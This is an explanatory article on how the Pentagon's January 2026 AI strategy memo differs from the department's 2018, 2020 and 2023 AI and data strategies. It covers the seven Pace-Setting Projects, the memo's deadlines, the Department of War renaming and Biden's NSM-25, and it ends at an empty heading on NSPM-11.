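# How the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy differs from its earlier AI strategies

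## What AI strategies did the Pentagon have before 2026?

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, signed a six-page memo under the title "Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War". In it Hegseth ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force. The aim, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, was to put speed first in the development of military AI. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress; the report dates from October 2026.)

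Before Hegseth's January 2026 memo, the Pentagon had an AI strategy dated 2018 and a data strategy from 2020. It replaced both with a single strategy in 2023.

"The Pentagon" is the everyday name for the US Defense Department, after its headquarters building. The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

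### Who makes policy, and in what form

The department has more than 2.8 million service members and civilians at over 4,800 sites. Federal law gives the Secretary of Defense "authority, direction and control" over all of it, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The Deputy Secretary is second in command, and Deputies signed much of the department's AI paperwork before 2026. The three military departments below them are the Army, the Navy (which includes the Marine Corps) and the Air Force (which includes the Space Force). Each has its own civilian secretary and organizes, trains and equips its forces. Separate combatant commands run operations around the world. The Pentagon calls all these bodies "components", and how far a central office can direct them has been a recurring problem in its AI policy. Since 2022 that office has been the CDAO, an abbreviation used for both the Chief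 Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and the officer's staff.

Statutes (acts of Congress) rank highest among the rules the department follows, and no Secretary can set one aside by memo. Below them are the department's own "issuances". The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) lists these as directives, instructions, manuals, administrative instructions and temporary "directive-type memorandums". Issuances take time because the offices concerned, which must include the Inspector General (the department's internal watchdog), comment on each draft, and lawyers review it.

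The same rules let a Secretary set policy outside that process by memo, which is quick to make. The Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), the directive that serves as the CDAO's charter, lets the officer write instructions to carry out policy from either a directive or a Secretary's memo. Often a directive later absorbs the memo. The charter, for example, cancelled four memos by Deputy Secretaries, the oldest from June 2018, and took over their content.

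A department strategy sets out aims and priorities, and its force depends on the orders, deadlines and money that follow. The three earlier AI strategies were published as booklets. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy is a Secretary's memo that also orders the department to carry it out.

### Project Maven and the 2018 strategy

In 2018, the Pentagon was buying and building narrow AI, which is software that learns one task from examples and does only that task. The flagship was Project Maven, which the department started in 2017. According to GAO, Maven's software picks out and identifies objects in images and video so that analysts can turn to unusual activity in near real time. To build such a system, people label many pictures of things like trucks and buildings, and training adjusts the model until it labels new pictures correctly. The resulting model can't forecast demand for spare parts,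 which takes another data set and another round of training. This helps explain why the Pentagon's papers from those years dwell on data, shared tools and choosing "use cases" one at a time.

Maven was also how many outsiders first heard of military AI, because Google employees refused in 2018 to support it, as Bryson Bort recalled in a commentary for the National Security Institute (2019). It was one of many projects. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Hoadley and Lucas, 2018) listed research under way in intelligence, logistics, cyberspace, command and control, and autonomous vehicles.

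*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) traces the Pentagon's AI policy to the American response to China's 2017 national AI plan. The first big step was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, a Deputy Secretary's memo created the center on 27 June 2018, and the staff of Dana Deasy, the department's Chief Information Officer, set it up. The department adopted its AI strategy the same summer and later declassified key parts, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence*. The outlet interprets the release as a response to critics, some of whom thought the Pentagon was careless about AI in weapons, while others thought it was too timid in the face of its rivals.

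The public summary came out on 12 February 2019, the date that Air & Space Forces Magazine (2019) gives, and one day after President Trump signed an executive order on AI. In the summary the Department of Defense set itself five tasks:

- deliver AI for key missions
- build a common foundation of data, tools and standards that units across the force could use for their own experiments
- train and recruit an AI workforce
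- work with companies, universities and allies
- lead in military ethics and AI safety

The last of these included a promise to write principles, which the Secretary kept in February 2020 with the five AI Ethical Principles.

The summary gives modest examples of what AI would do: analyze imagery, warn the operators of aircraft and vehicles of hidden dangers, take over repetitive office work, and predict when parts would fail on the F-16 and F-35 fighters, the E-3 radar plane and the Bradley armored vehicle. The purpose was to "empower, not replace, those who serve".

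The Joint AI Center was to lead "National Mission Initiatives", for which it would assemble mixed teams to work on a few urgent problems common to the whole force. It would also help individual services shape and speed up their own projects. In both cases, the staff would start with a prototype and turn what they learned into processes that other projects could repeat.

In its strategy summary, the Department of Defense named China once, alongside Russia, and said both were investing heavily in military AI, sometimes in ways that "raise questions regarding international norms and human rights". It said these investments threatened to erode American advantages and destabilize the international order. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) made the document sound harsher, reporting that the Pentagon had cast Chinese intelligent weapons as an existential threat to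 that order. The summary does not use the word "existential", and its warning covers both countries.

The strategy's main weakness was its implementation. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reviewed nine of the department's AI-related strategies and plans and found no full account of the resources and investments needed or of the risks of adopting AI. The department agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations.

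### The 2020 data strategy

Narrow AI needs labeled data, and the Pentagon's data sat in thousands of separate systems. In October 2020 the department released an 11-page data strategy, which Nextgov's *DOD Unveils First Enterprisewide Data Strategy* (2020) described as the first to cover the whole department. (The department's own 2023 strategy refers to it as "revised", without saying what it revised.)

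In the foreword to the Pentagon's data strategy, then Deputy Secretary David Norquist told leaders to "treat data as a weapon system". The Department of Defense's *Executive Summary* of the strategy describes its vision as an organization that uses data "at speed and scale for operational advantage and increased efficiency". The strategy's seven goals, known by the acronym VAULTIS, are to make data visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. Its first priorities were joint warfighting, decisions by senior leaders, and business analytics. The department's components were to write their own measurable plans, overseen by its Chief Data Officer and a data council.

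AI is a small part of the document. It predicts that training data and the models built from it will become the department's most valuable digital assets, and it makes the Chief Data Officer responsible for managing both.

In the foreword, Norquist described an "era of great power competition" and wrote that adversaries were "racing to amass data superiority", but he did not name any country. Hegseth also wrote of a race in his January 2026 memo, from which Courtney quotes the words "this transformation is a race".

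### The founding of the CDAO

By the end of 2021, several Pentagon offices had responsibilities for AI and data. On 8 December, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) above the Joint AI Center, the Chief Data Officer and the Defense Digital Service, a small in-house team of software specialists. The Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), the memo Hicks used to open the office on 1 February 2022, added a fourth body, the Comptroller's analytics office. The CDAO was to lead strategy and policy on data and AI, remove barriers to adopting them, build shared digital services, and spread solutions that had already worked somewhere in the department.

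Hicks wrote in both memos that nothing in them superseded existing statutory requirements. One such requirement was an immediate obstacle, because Congress had specified in the defense act for 2020 that the Chief Data Officer reports through the Chief Information Officer. Hicks could move that officer's staff into the CDAO but could not change the reporting line, so she told the CDAO to draft a change in the law for Congress to consider.

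Hicks wanted the memos turned into a chartering directive by 1 June 2022, but it was still a draft two years after that date, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). Officials blamed the amount of coordination across the department and a shortage of staff. Meanwhile, more than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four offices that the CDAO had absorbed, and the CDAO and the Chief Information Officer disagreed about who was in charge of "digital infrastructure".

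The charter took effect on 18 November 2024, four days after the Inspector General's report. In August 2026, a year after moving the CDAO under its research and engineering chief, the department still had not finished a companion document on the components' responsibilities to the CDAO. Officials told GAO at the time that they expected to finish it by April 2027.

### The 2023 strategy and its guidance

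Hicks presented the third strategy on 2 November 2023, the same week as President Biden's executive order on AI, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils New AI Adoption Strategy* (2023). It replaced the 2018 and 2020 strategies. Nextgov's *DOD's new AI and data strategy aims to scale adoption* (2023) reports that Hicks attributed the update to advances in industry, especially in "federated" systems, where data stays with its owners and others access it through common standards.

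The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) set the goal of "decision advantage", which means making better decisions than an opponent and making them sooner. The department divided this goal into five results, ranging from battlefield awareness and "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) to efficient office work. It planned six lines of effort to achieve them: better data, useful applications, governance with fewer policy barriers, shared infrastructure, partnerships, and digital talent. A pyramid called the "AI Hierarchy of Needs" shows how these capabilities build on each other, with good data at the base, analytics above it, and Responsible AI, the department's approach to lawful and trustworthy AI, at the top.

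The 2023 strategy left much to the department's components. Each had 60 days to name an office responsible for the strategy, and each could then fit the work to its own missions and the state of its data. Defense Daily's *Pentagon's CDAO Developing Guidance To Implement New AI Strategy* described this as a shift to a decentralized approach, and the department summed up the 2018 strategy as a call for centralized infrastructure. The shift was only partial, however. The 2018 summary had already called for "decentralized development and experimentation" on top of the common foundation, and in 2023 the department still told components to centralize certain AI development platforms because experts were scarce.

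By then, the Department of Defense named fewer rivals. It wrote of deterring "the People's Republic of China and other strategic competitors", which had been open about their plans to field AI for military advantage, but no longer named Russia. Hicks added in the foreword that the United States would not outpace its adversaries "through imitation" and would instead rely on its own strengths, including democratic values, an open society and allies.

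Sources disagree about when the implementation guidance was finished. GAO dates it to March 2024 and says it includes a yearly review of the strategy and a method for measuring results. The Department of Defense Inspector General found it still in draft in June 2024. The CDAO's office replied that it had emailed the guidance out and was following it, and that no formal signature was needed because Hicks had approved the strategy itself. (The reply dates the email to 12 March 2023, almost eight months before the strategy came out, which must be a mistake for 2024.) A working group with people from 44 Pentagon organizations met in March and May 2024 to settle how to measure progress. The Inspector General closed the matter after receiving a final version. The dispute was partly about the guidance's purpose. The CDAO had planned a set of best practices from the beginning, according to Defense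 Daily, but the Inspector General was looking for an implementation plan.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a briefing from June, still lists the earlier strategy among the documents that guide the adoption of AI in the armed forces, five months after Hegseth signed the new one.

### The arrival of language models

OpenAI's ChatGPT made large language models famous in November 2022, while the department was drafting its 2023 strategy. A large language model is trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Users can then type instructions for it to summarize, translate, draft or write code. Unlike Maven's image recognition, it does not need a new labeled data set for every job.

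In 2018 the Pentagon defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, which was broad enough to include generative AI. GAO still gives that definition in 2026. The main text of the strategy, which security reviewers cleared in June 2023, does not mention generative AI or language models, though the drafters expected AI tools to become "nearly ubiquitous" and their development to be "nonlinear".

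The department assigned generative AI to a separate group, Task Force Lima, which worked in 2023 and 2024. According to Courtney, its job was to evaluate military uses of the technology, and it offered a quick way to experiment. Courtney counts it among the Army's efforts, but it was a department-wide body under the CDAO. The Pentagon's early work on language models therefore took place alongside its AI strategy, which remained a plan for data, analytics and the older kind of AI.

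## What does the January 2026 memo order?

Hegseth's January 2026 memo moved language models from a side project to the center of the Pentagon's AI strategy. The Department of War (2026) published it as a letter to senior Pentagon leaders, the combatant commanders and the heads of defense agencies. Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back". He said staff should ask how they would have designed a procedure or a way of fighting if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild it that way instead of only adding AI to existing work.

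Hegseth listed four means of getting there:

- let people throughout the department experiment with the leading American AI models, and reward those who rethink old methods around AI
- find and remove bureaucratic barriers
- invest where the United States already has an edge, which for Hegseth means computing power, model development, entrepreneurs, capital markets and data from two decades of military and intelligence operations
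- run seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to show how fast the department can work

The memo also orders the CDAO to use the projects to finish the "foundational AI enablers" (infrastructure, data, models, policies and talent) and open them to every other program in the department at once. For instance, if one project gets a new model running on a classified network, other programs should be able to use it too.

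Hegseth gave no budget figure. The memo refers to existing AI programs and staff, and cites the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law, as a source of quick money. It also refers to a "Joint Acceleration Reserve", an expanded pool of funds that leaders withhold from regular budgets.

### The seven Pace-Setting Projects

A month before the memo, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told reporters that the coming plan would probably sort AI uses into office work, intelligence and warfighting. His examples of warfighting uses were logistics, planning, modeling and simulation (Vincent, 2025, *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale*). Hegseth kept the three groups, but his warfighting projects extend to drone warfare and the "kill chain".

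Swarm Forge is the first of three warfighting projects. Hegseth called it a "competitive mechanism" that brings elite military units together with technology companies to find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with AI and against it. The memo gives no examples. Breaking Defense, in *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*, found most of the project descriptions "brief and broad" and guessed that one example might be AI that coordinates defenses against missiles and drone swarms. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office launched the project with US Special Operations Command. Cameron Stanley, who became head of the office in January, told Congress in May that Swarm Forge develops semi-autonomous swarms. His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) also briefly describes most of the other projects.

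Agent Network is for AI agents. An agent is software, usually built around a language model, that works through a task in several steps and operates other programs to do it. Hegseth wants agents for "battle management and decision support", from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes the aim as putting agents into command systems such as Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and which American forces now use for targeting. The partners include the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. One hope is that commanders will get new target options in seconds, Tucker (2026) reported in June in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

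Ender's Foundry, named after the novel *Ender's Game*, is to speed up AI-enabled simulation and connect it more tightly to operations and the development of new systems. According to Stanley, the CDAO and DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency) feed it data from live exercises. The military can then use the simulations to develop new tactics and better ways for people and machines to fight together.

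Open Arsenal, one of the memo's two intelligence projects, aims to turn technical intelligence, which is information about how an enemy's equipment works, into weapons "in hours not years". Breaking Defense suggests that the department may want to update the software and data files of existing weapons quickly when it discovers a new enemy technology. This is more plausible than building new weapons, such as missiles, in hours.

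Project Grant has the least clear purpose. Hegseth wrote that it would change deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This could mean using AI to choose military moves, such as where to send ships, and then to judge how an adversary reacts, but the memo doesn't explain. Stanley told Congress that Project Grant and the other intelligence project break down barriers between "Title 10" and "Title 50" data, named after the parts of federal law that govern the armed forces and intelligence work. This describes an obstacle to the project more than its purpose.

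The last two projects are for the department's everyday work. GenAI.mil is a website that gives staff access to commercial language models. The Pentagon had launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for sensitive but unclassified data, so it was the only one of the seven projects that the public already knew about. Hegseth now wanted leading American models on it for all three million civilian and military personnel, at every level of classification. Enterprise Agents is to produce a "playbook" for building AI agents quickly and securely and using them for office tasks.

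Stanley explained the project format as an alternative to the "program of record", the Pentagon's standard way of buying a system over many years. In his view, that approach suits scale but not speed. His model was Project Maven, whose engineers sat with military users to study how they worked before building tools for them.

Each project has one leader, who works with a sponsoring organization. The memo doesn't name the leaders. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has since appointed a deputy for each of the three groups and assigned Andrew Mapes, its acting second-in-command, to oversee the projects. Teams must show their progress every month to the Deputy Secretary and to Michael. The users who will take over each system had to give a first demonstration of it within six months. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the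 department missed this deadline. They saw the demonstrations as a chance to prove that the strategy had produced real capability and not just faster fielding.

Hegseth also ordered every military department, combatant command, defense agency and field activity to choose at least three projects of its own to "fast-follow" the seven, using the same format. The CDAO is to rank this larger group by speed and impact. The group also includes "special initiatives" in classified annexes, one of which Hegseth sent separately with the memo, so outsiders cannot tell how much of what he ordered is covered by the seven public projects.

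### Computing power and people

Hegseth promised "substantial resources" for computing, from data centers to "the edge", meaning ships, vehicles and units in the field. The department would draw on private investment, work with other agencies on technical standards for secure data centers, and use the computing platform of the Genesis Mission, President Trump's program for AI in science. This part of the memo includes no deadlines, locations or dollar amounts.

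Stanley gave Congress a more concrete plan in May. National centers of at least 100 megawatts would train the largest models on classified data. Regional centers of at least 10 megawatts would adapt models to one part of the world, for example to local dialects in intercepted communications. Portable units of up to one megawatt would analyze drone footage and other data on the spot, even without a connection.

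Hegseth told the whole department to use its special hiring and pay authorities, which let it recruit technical staff outside the usual civil service rules. He also required every component to submit a plan for hiring and developing AI staff. In 2023 the Department of Defense had likewise told components to use such authorities, but it put most of its effort into retraining existing staff, while Hegseth put more weight on recruiting. The department had vacancies to fill because many senior leaders and technical employees had left the CDAO during the Trump administration's workforce cuts. According to Vincent, Michael and his team held weekly "recruiting Tuesdays", when they called and interviewed candidates.

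### The seven "acceleration expectations"

In the second half of the memo, Hegseth set out seven approaches that he expects the department to adopt:

- "Speed Wins": measure how quickly the department learns and adopts AI, and treat this as decisive.
- "AI Model Parity": deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release.
- "Wartime Approach to Blockers": clear obstacles to data sharing, software approval, testing, contracting and hiring, partly through a monthly Barrier Removal Board.
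- "Competition > Centralized Planning": have small teams compete, and judge them by results in the field.
- "AI-Native Warfighting": build AI and autonomy into military plans, tactics and experiments.
- "Modular Open Architectures": buy systems with parts that other companies can replace.
- "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'": reject models with ideological "tuning", or with usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

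The memo sets a stricter test for modular architecture than the 2023 strategy, which already favored open standards and warned against dependence on a single vendor. Hegseth required program managers to obtain enough documentation for another company to connect its own product "without prime contractor support", meaning without help from the company that holds the main contract. He tied this to AI's pace, since a system that only its maker can alter is hard to keep up to date with new models. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that people generally see open architectures as good for start-ups. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) warns that contractors will face pressure to reveal how their products connect and store data, and will need to protect their trade secrets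 while doing so.

The memo required every service chief and combatant commander to appoint an AI Integration Lead for AI-native warfighting. The lead works with the CDAO so that new AI tools and new ways of fighting develop together. A senior official on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer, monitors the services' ideas for fighting with AI and reports to Hegseth every quarter.

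### Metrics and budgets

Hegseth ordered the CDAO to create two sets of metrics. One covers the speed of the Pace-Setting Projects, including how quickly they deploy AI and how long their operational cycles take. The other covers how much people use AI systems and what difference the systems make to missions.

Hegseth wrote that the department would decide which efforts to fund in future and which capabilities to retire "principally" on the basis of the second set of metrics. He compared this to a market in which small teams compete and are judged by their numbers. His funding rule relies on results in the field, whereas under the 2023 strategy a capability was supposed to earn wide adoption by succeeding in "rigorous testing".

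A rule like this can stop the department from paying for software that nobody opens. But usage is much easier to measure than mission impact, and the memo does not define either one or give their relative weight. If usage counts most, an office that wants to keep its budget has a reason to push staff to use a tool even if it doesn't help them. A system meant for rare emergencies could also score badly for years and then prove essential. The word "principally" leaves officials some room to consider such cases.

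The Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, who runs the Pentagon's office for analyzing budgets and programs, will review exercises and experiments for "resourcing adjustment" if they "do not meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities". Hegseth did not write that they would lose money, but he implied that they could. He also did not define "meaningfully". He ordered the CDAO to write criteria for good experiments with AI, which might supply a definition, but he set no deadline for them.

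### Deadlines, and how the form differs from 2023

The table lists the one-time orders to which the Department of War memo attaches a date, counted from 9 January 2026.

| Order | Responsible office | Due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose at least three "fast-follow" projects | Each military department, combatant command, defense agency and field activity | 30 days (8 February) |
| Appoint an AI Integration Lead | Each service chief and combatant commander | 30 days (8 February) |
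| Send current data catalogs to the CDAO | Military departments and other components | 30 days (8 February) |
| Give intelligence data parallel treatment | Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security | 30 days (8 February) |
| Submit AI hiring and talent plans | Each component | 60 days (10 March) |
| Approve, reject or change those plans | Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness | 30 days after that (9 April at the latest) |
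| Set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of AI models | CDAO | 90 days (9 April) |
| Put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | 180 days (8 July) |
| Hold first demonstrations of the Pace-Setting Projects | Project leaders, with the users who will take over the systems | Six months (9 July) |

The orders without a deadline include both sets of metrics, the expansion of computing power, and an instruction to the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo.

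The 2023 strategy set one comparable deadline, 60 days to name a responsible office, and left the details to the components. The CDAO would later agree on performance measures with them and report once a year through a council of senior officials. At the time, the department wrote about "the necessity of consensus building" among offices that share authority. Hegseth replaced most of this with named projects, individual leaders, dates and monthly reports. GovWin IQ's *A Wartime Approach to AI* (2026), a market analysis for contractors, similarly contrasts the high-level vision of many strategies with the near-term, measurable work in the 2026 strategy.

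The two documents are closer on how to develop software. In 2023 the department also wanted quick feedback from users, experiments in the field and deployment "measured in hours or days, not months or years". Hegseth added a requirement that specific people answer for this work on particular dates.

Most of Hegseth's 30-day orders require a list, a catalog or an appointment, which an office can supply on time without changing how it works. The demonstrations were more demanding, but the memo does not specify what they had to show. A project like Swarm Forge could pass with either a few drones on a test range or a system that troops were ready to use.

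### The Starbase speech

Hegseth presented the strategy on Monday, 12 January 2026, at Starbase, the Texas town that SpaceX built around its rocket factory. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, introduced him. That evening the Pentagon released three memos, all dated 9 January. One was the AI strategy. Another made Michael the department's only chief technology officer and abolished three innovation councils. The third split up Advana, the Pentagon's main data analytics platform, so that financial audits would no longer share a program with military data. The press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, gave the strategy the name many people now use.

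The Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, differs from the memo in several places. Hegseth described six "new rules", covering speed, blockers, computing, talent, responsible AI and data, while the memo lists seven expectations. He gave the CDAO 30 days to define the speed metrics, a deadline the memo doesn't include. He also promised "quarterly force on force combat labs", in which units would try out AI-coordinated swarms, cyber defense by AI agents, and command spread over many locations. The memo calls for continuous experiments but doesn't mention these labs. Hegseth also spoke of data centers on military land, which are not in the memo. In the department's own news story, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez described this as the department pursuing its own computing power.

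Hegseth spent much of the speech attacking the way the Pentagon had run technology projects. He complained of committees that "coordinated but never decided" and of projects with no accountable owner. He said each of the seven projects would have "one owner who reports monthly". He expected listeners to wonder whether this was another reorganization and another set of strategies that "brief well", and answered that it completed earlier reforms of how the department sets requirements and buys weapons.

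Two former directors of the Joint AI Center, the CDAO's predecessor, had doubts, mainly about the new organization chart. Jack Shanahan told Breaking Defense that the changes looked "pretty good on paper" but that he remained cynical about their execution, given how the Pentagon operates. He also said the lines between Michael's office and the units under it were blurred, and predicted friction. His successor, Mike Groen, agreed and said he looked forward to the day "we stop writing org charts and start writing code".

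### What the memo leaves out

Hegseth did not mention the AI Ethical Principles of 2020 in the memo. The 2023 strategy had committed the department to all five by name. He also left out Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, although he asked for more autonomy in military planning and experiments. Defense One pointed out the omission of ethics on the day the memo was released. Hegseth did not rescind either document, and leaving them out of the memo does not cancel them.

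In the memo, Hegseth wrote of "adversaries", "the enemy" and an "AI arms race" but named no rival country. He did not name China or Russia at Starbase either. The classified annex may be more specific. In May, Stanley told Congress that deterring China is one of the aims the strategy supports.

The memo does not mention the 2023 strategy, and Hegseth did not state that his own replaces it. He cited only one Biden-era document by title, the May 2021 data memo "Creating Data Advantage", and demanded that the department finally obey it.

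## How does the memo follow from Trump administration policy and the Department of War renaming?

Hegseth presented the January 2026 memo as the military part of President Trump's AI policy. The memo opens with a quotation from one of Trump's executive orders. Hegseth wrote that the United States had established its lead in military AI during Trump's first term, but he did not mention the Pentagon's 2018 and 2020 strategies, which date from that term.

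In its press release, the Department of War called the strategy "Mandated by President Trump". In the memo, Hegseth cited two broad policies but no presidential order to write a Pentagon AI strategy, and he gave the detailed orders in his own name.

### Trump's AI policies of 2025

Hegseth quoted Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which in January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. He narrowed this goal to "Military AI Dominance", a phrase the memo repeats. The order also eliminated earlier AI policies, as AFCEA noted, and the memo later took a similar approach to bureaucratic barriers.

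Trump's main target was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The Department of the Air Force groups the order with the Pentagon's 2023 strategy in its guide to AI policy, and that association may help explain why Hegseth passed over the strategy.

In April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14265, "Modernizing Defense Acquisitions and Spurring Innovation in the Defense Industrial Base", on how the Pentagon buys weapons and technology. The order foreshadowed Hegseth's demand for faster contracting. He did not cite it in the memo, but he said at Starbase that the AI strategy completed earlier reforms of weapons buying.

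Hegseth cited the administration's general AI program, the July 2025 AI Action Plan, once for the goal of an "AI-first" force and once for cooperation with allies. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy, according to a June 2026 White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

The Pentagon was already using the phrase "AI-first" before the January 2026 strategy. On 13 November 2025, Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, cut the department's list of critical technologies from fourteen to six, including "Applied Artificial Intelligence". He wrote in a memo that the department "must become an 'AI-First' organization", in alignment with the Action Plan. The University of Arizona's *War Department refocuses on AI, hypersonics and directed energy* (2025), a report on the memo, attributes the "AI-First"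 instruction to the Action Plan, but Michael wrote only that his goal fits the plan.

The memo's ban on ideological "tuning" closely matches a second policy from July 2025. Trump ordered federal agencies not to use AI models that include "ideological biases or social agendas", according to the fact sheet. Hegseth did not cite this order when he issued the ban six months later, but the press release had a similar theme, with a promise to "eradicate woke DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) from the department's AI. Congress had already used the defense act for 2026 to remove DEI provisions from the laws that govern the department, according to the House Armed Services Committee.

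Holland & Knight also lists two government-wide AI memoranda as sources for the memo, but Hegseth cited neither. He also gave no presidential source for several of his most specific rules: the 30-day deadline for new models, the Barrier Removal Board, and the any-lawful-use clause.

### The Department of War name

Trump signed *Executive Order 14347* (2025) on 5 September 2025, four months before the memo. The order gives the Department of Defense the "secondary title" Department of War but does not change its legal name. Hegseth may call himself Secretary of War in official letters, public statements, ceremonies and non-statutory executive branch documents, and his subordinates may adapt their titles to match. Other agencies must accept the new names unless they would confuse legal or international obligations. The old name still controls in statutes until Congress changes it.

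In the order, Trump noted that George Washington signed the law creating a Department of War in August 1789, and he credited that department and the Department of the Navy with victory in the War of 1812 and both world wars. He also argued that the name "ensures peace through strength" by showing a willingness to fight and win wars, "not just to defend".

The historical parallel is loose because the old Department of War was only one part of today's department. EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law* reports that a 1947 law turned the old department into the Department of the Army. The larger organization above the services took the name Department of Defense in 1949.

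Only Congress can change the department's legal name. Representative Tim Burchett introduced a bill to write Trump's order into law, the *Restoring the United States Department of War Act* (2025), eleven days after Trump signed the order. The main attempt is now in the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy and authorizes most defense spending, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) explains. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212. One section would treat references to the Department of Defense in federal laws and records as references to the Department of War. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill with a similar section by 18 votes to 9. As of late November 2026, Congress had not enacted either bill.

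The close House vote is weak evidence of opinion on the name, because Democrats objected to the bill's steep increases in military spending and its conservative social policies (Freking, 2026, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*). Adam Smith, the top Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, did attack the renaming itself, calling it "one of the dumbest things that has been done by this administration" (Latin Times, 2026, *Republicans Push to Enshrine 'Department of War' Name in Defense Bill*).

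The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a limited rollout of the secondary name would cost about $10 million and a broad, rapid one up to $125 million, according to EconoTimes. Changing the name by law could cost hundreds of millions. In a mid-November draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still assigned next year's money to the "Department of Defense".

Hegseth's AI memo uses the same vocabulary as the renaming. He asked the department to carry out the strategy with "the Warrior Ethos", wrote of a "wartime footing", and told the CDAO to act as a "Wartime CDAO". But none of the memo's provisions depends on the new name. Trump's renaming order gave Hegseth no additional power over contracts, data, software or staff. His authority over the department comes from statutes that still use the title Secretary of Defense.

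Hegseth told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war", but this concerned their attitude, and he didn't invoke any special wartime powers. He told the CDAO to make full use of "statutory and delegated authorities". The memo still uses the department's old name in places, such as where it orders compliance with the "DoD Data Decrees".

A stronger case for the renaming is that it might change how people behave. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote in October 2026 that "Words define the mission, and the mission drives everything else". An official who thinks in terms of war might accept an unproven tool sooner than one who thinks in terms of defense, and Hegseth left many such judgments to officials. But Parnell was writing mainly about the signal to allies and adversaries, and EconoTimes points out that he offered no measure of whether they had changed their behavior.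 The two policies Hegseth cited also predate the new name, so the push for AI dominance did not begin with it.

### NSM-25, the policy still in force in January 2026

When Hegseth signed his memo, Biden's directive of 24 October 2024 on AI in national security, NSM-25, was still formally in force. That directive, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), set three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security "with appropriate safeguards", and to build international rules for it. Biden issued it to carry out a section of Executive Order 14110, so it was among the policies Trump had targeted in January 2025, but Trump did not rescind it until June 2026.

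Biden also wanted agencies to move quickly, warning that the United States risked losing ground to its competitors if it failed to act with "responsible speed". He told agencies to use all available authorities to hire technical staff, make it easier for new companies to compete for contracts, and consider large-scale AI when planning computing facilities. Hegseth's memo shares all these aims, but Biden attached more conditions to the use of AI.

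Biden placed most of those conditions in a separate framework that sorted AI uses by risk and was to be as public as possible. The framework had to prohibit activities that posed unacceptable risk and identify "high-impact" ones, including those where AI output was "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, human rights, privacy, safety or democratic values. A system that selects people for surveillance would probably count as high-impact, while one that drafts routine emails would not.

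For high-impact uses, the minimum requirements were to:

- assess the expected benefits and the potential risks
- assess the quality of the data
- carry out sufficient test and evaluation
- reduce unlawful discrimination and harmful bias
- train, assess and oversee the people involved
- monitor the system while it is in use
- provide extra safeguards for service members, federal employees and people with job offers

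Each agency also had to inventory its high-impact AI every year and appoint a board to govern AI. Biden allowed exceptions through a waiver process for weighing the protections against the needs of critical missions.

For almost five months, the Pentagon had instructions from both Biden's directive, NSM-25, and Hegseth's memo. Hegseth did not mention NSM-25, and a Secretary cannot cancel a president's directive. The two documents did not flatly contradict each other, because Hegseth never told staff to skip the tests for high-impact AI. But he listed test and evaluation among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate, while Biden had made testing a condition of use.

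### What NSPM-11 changed

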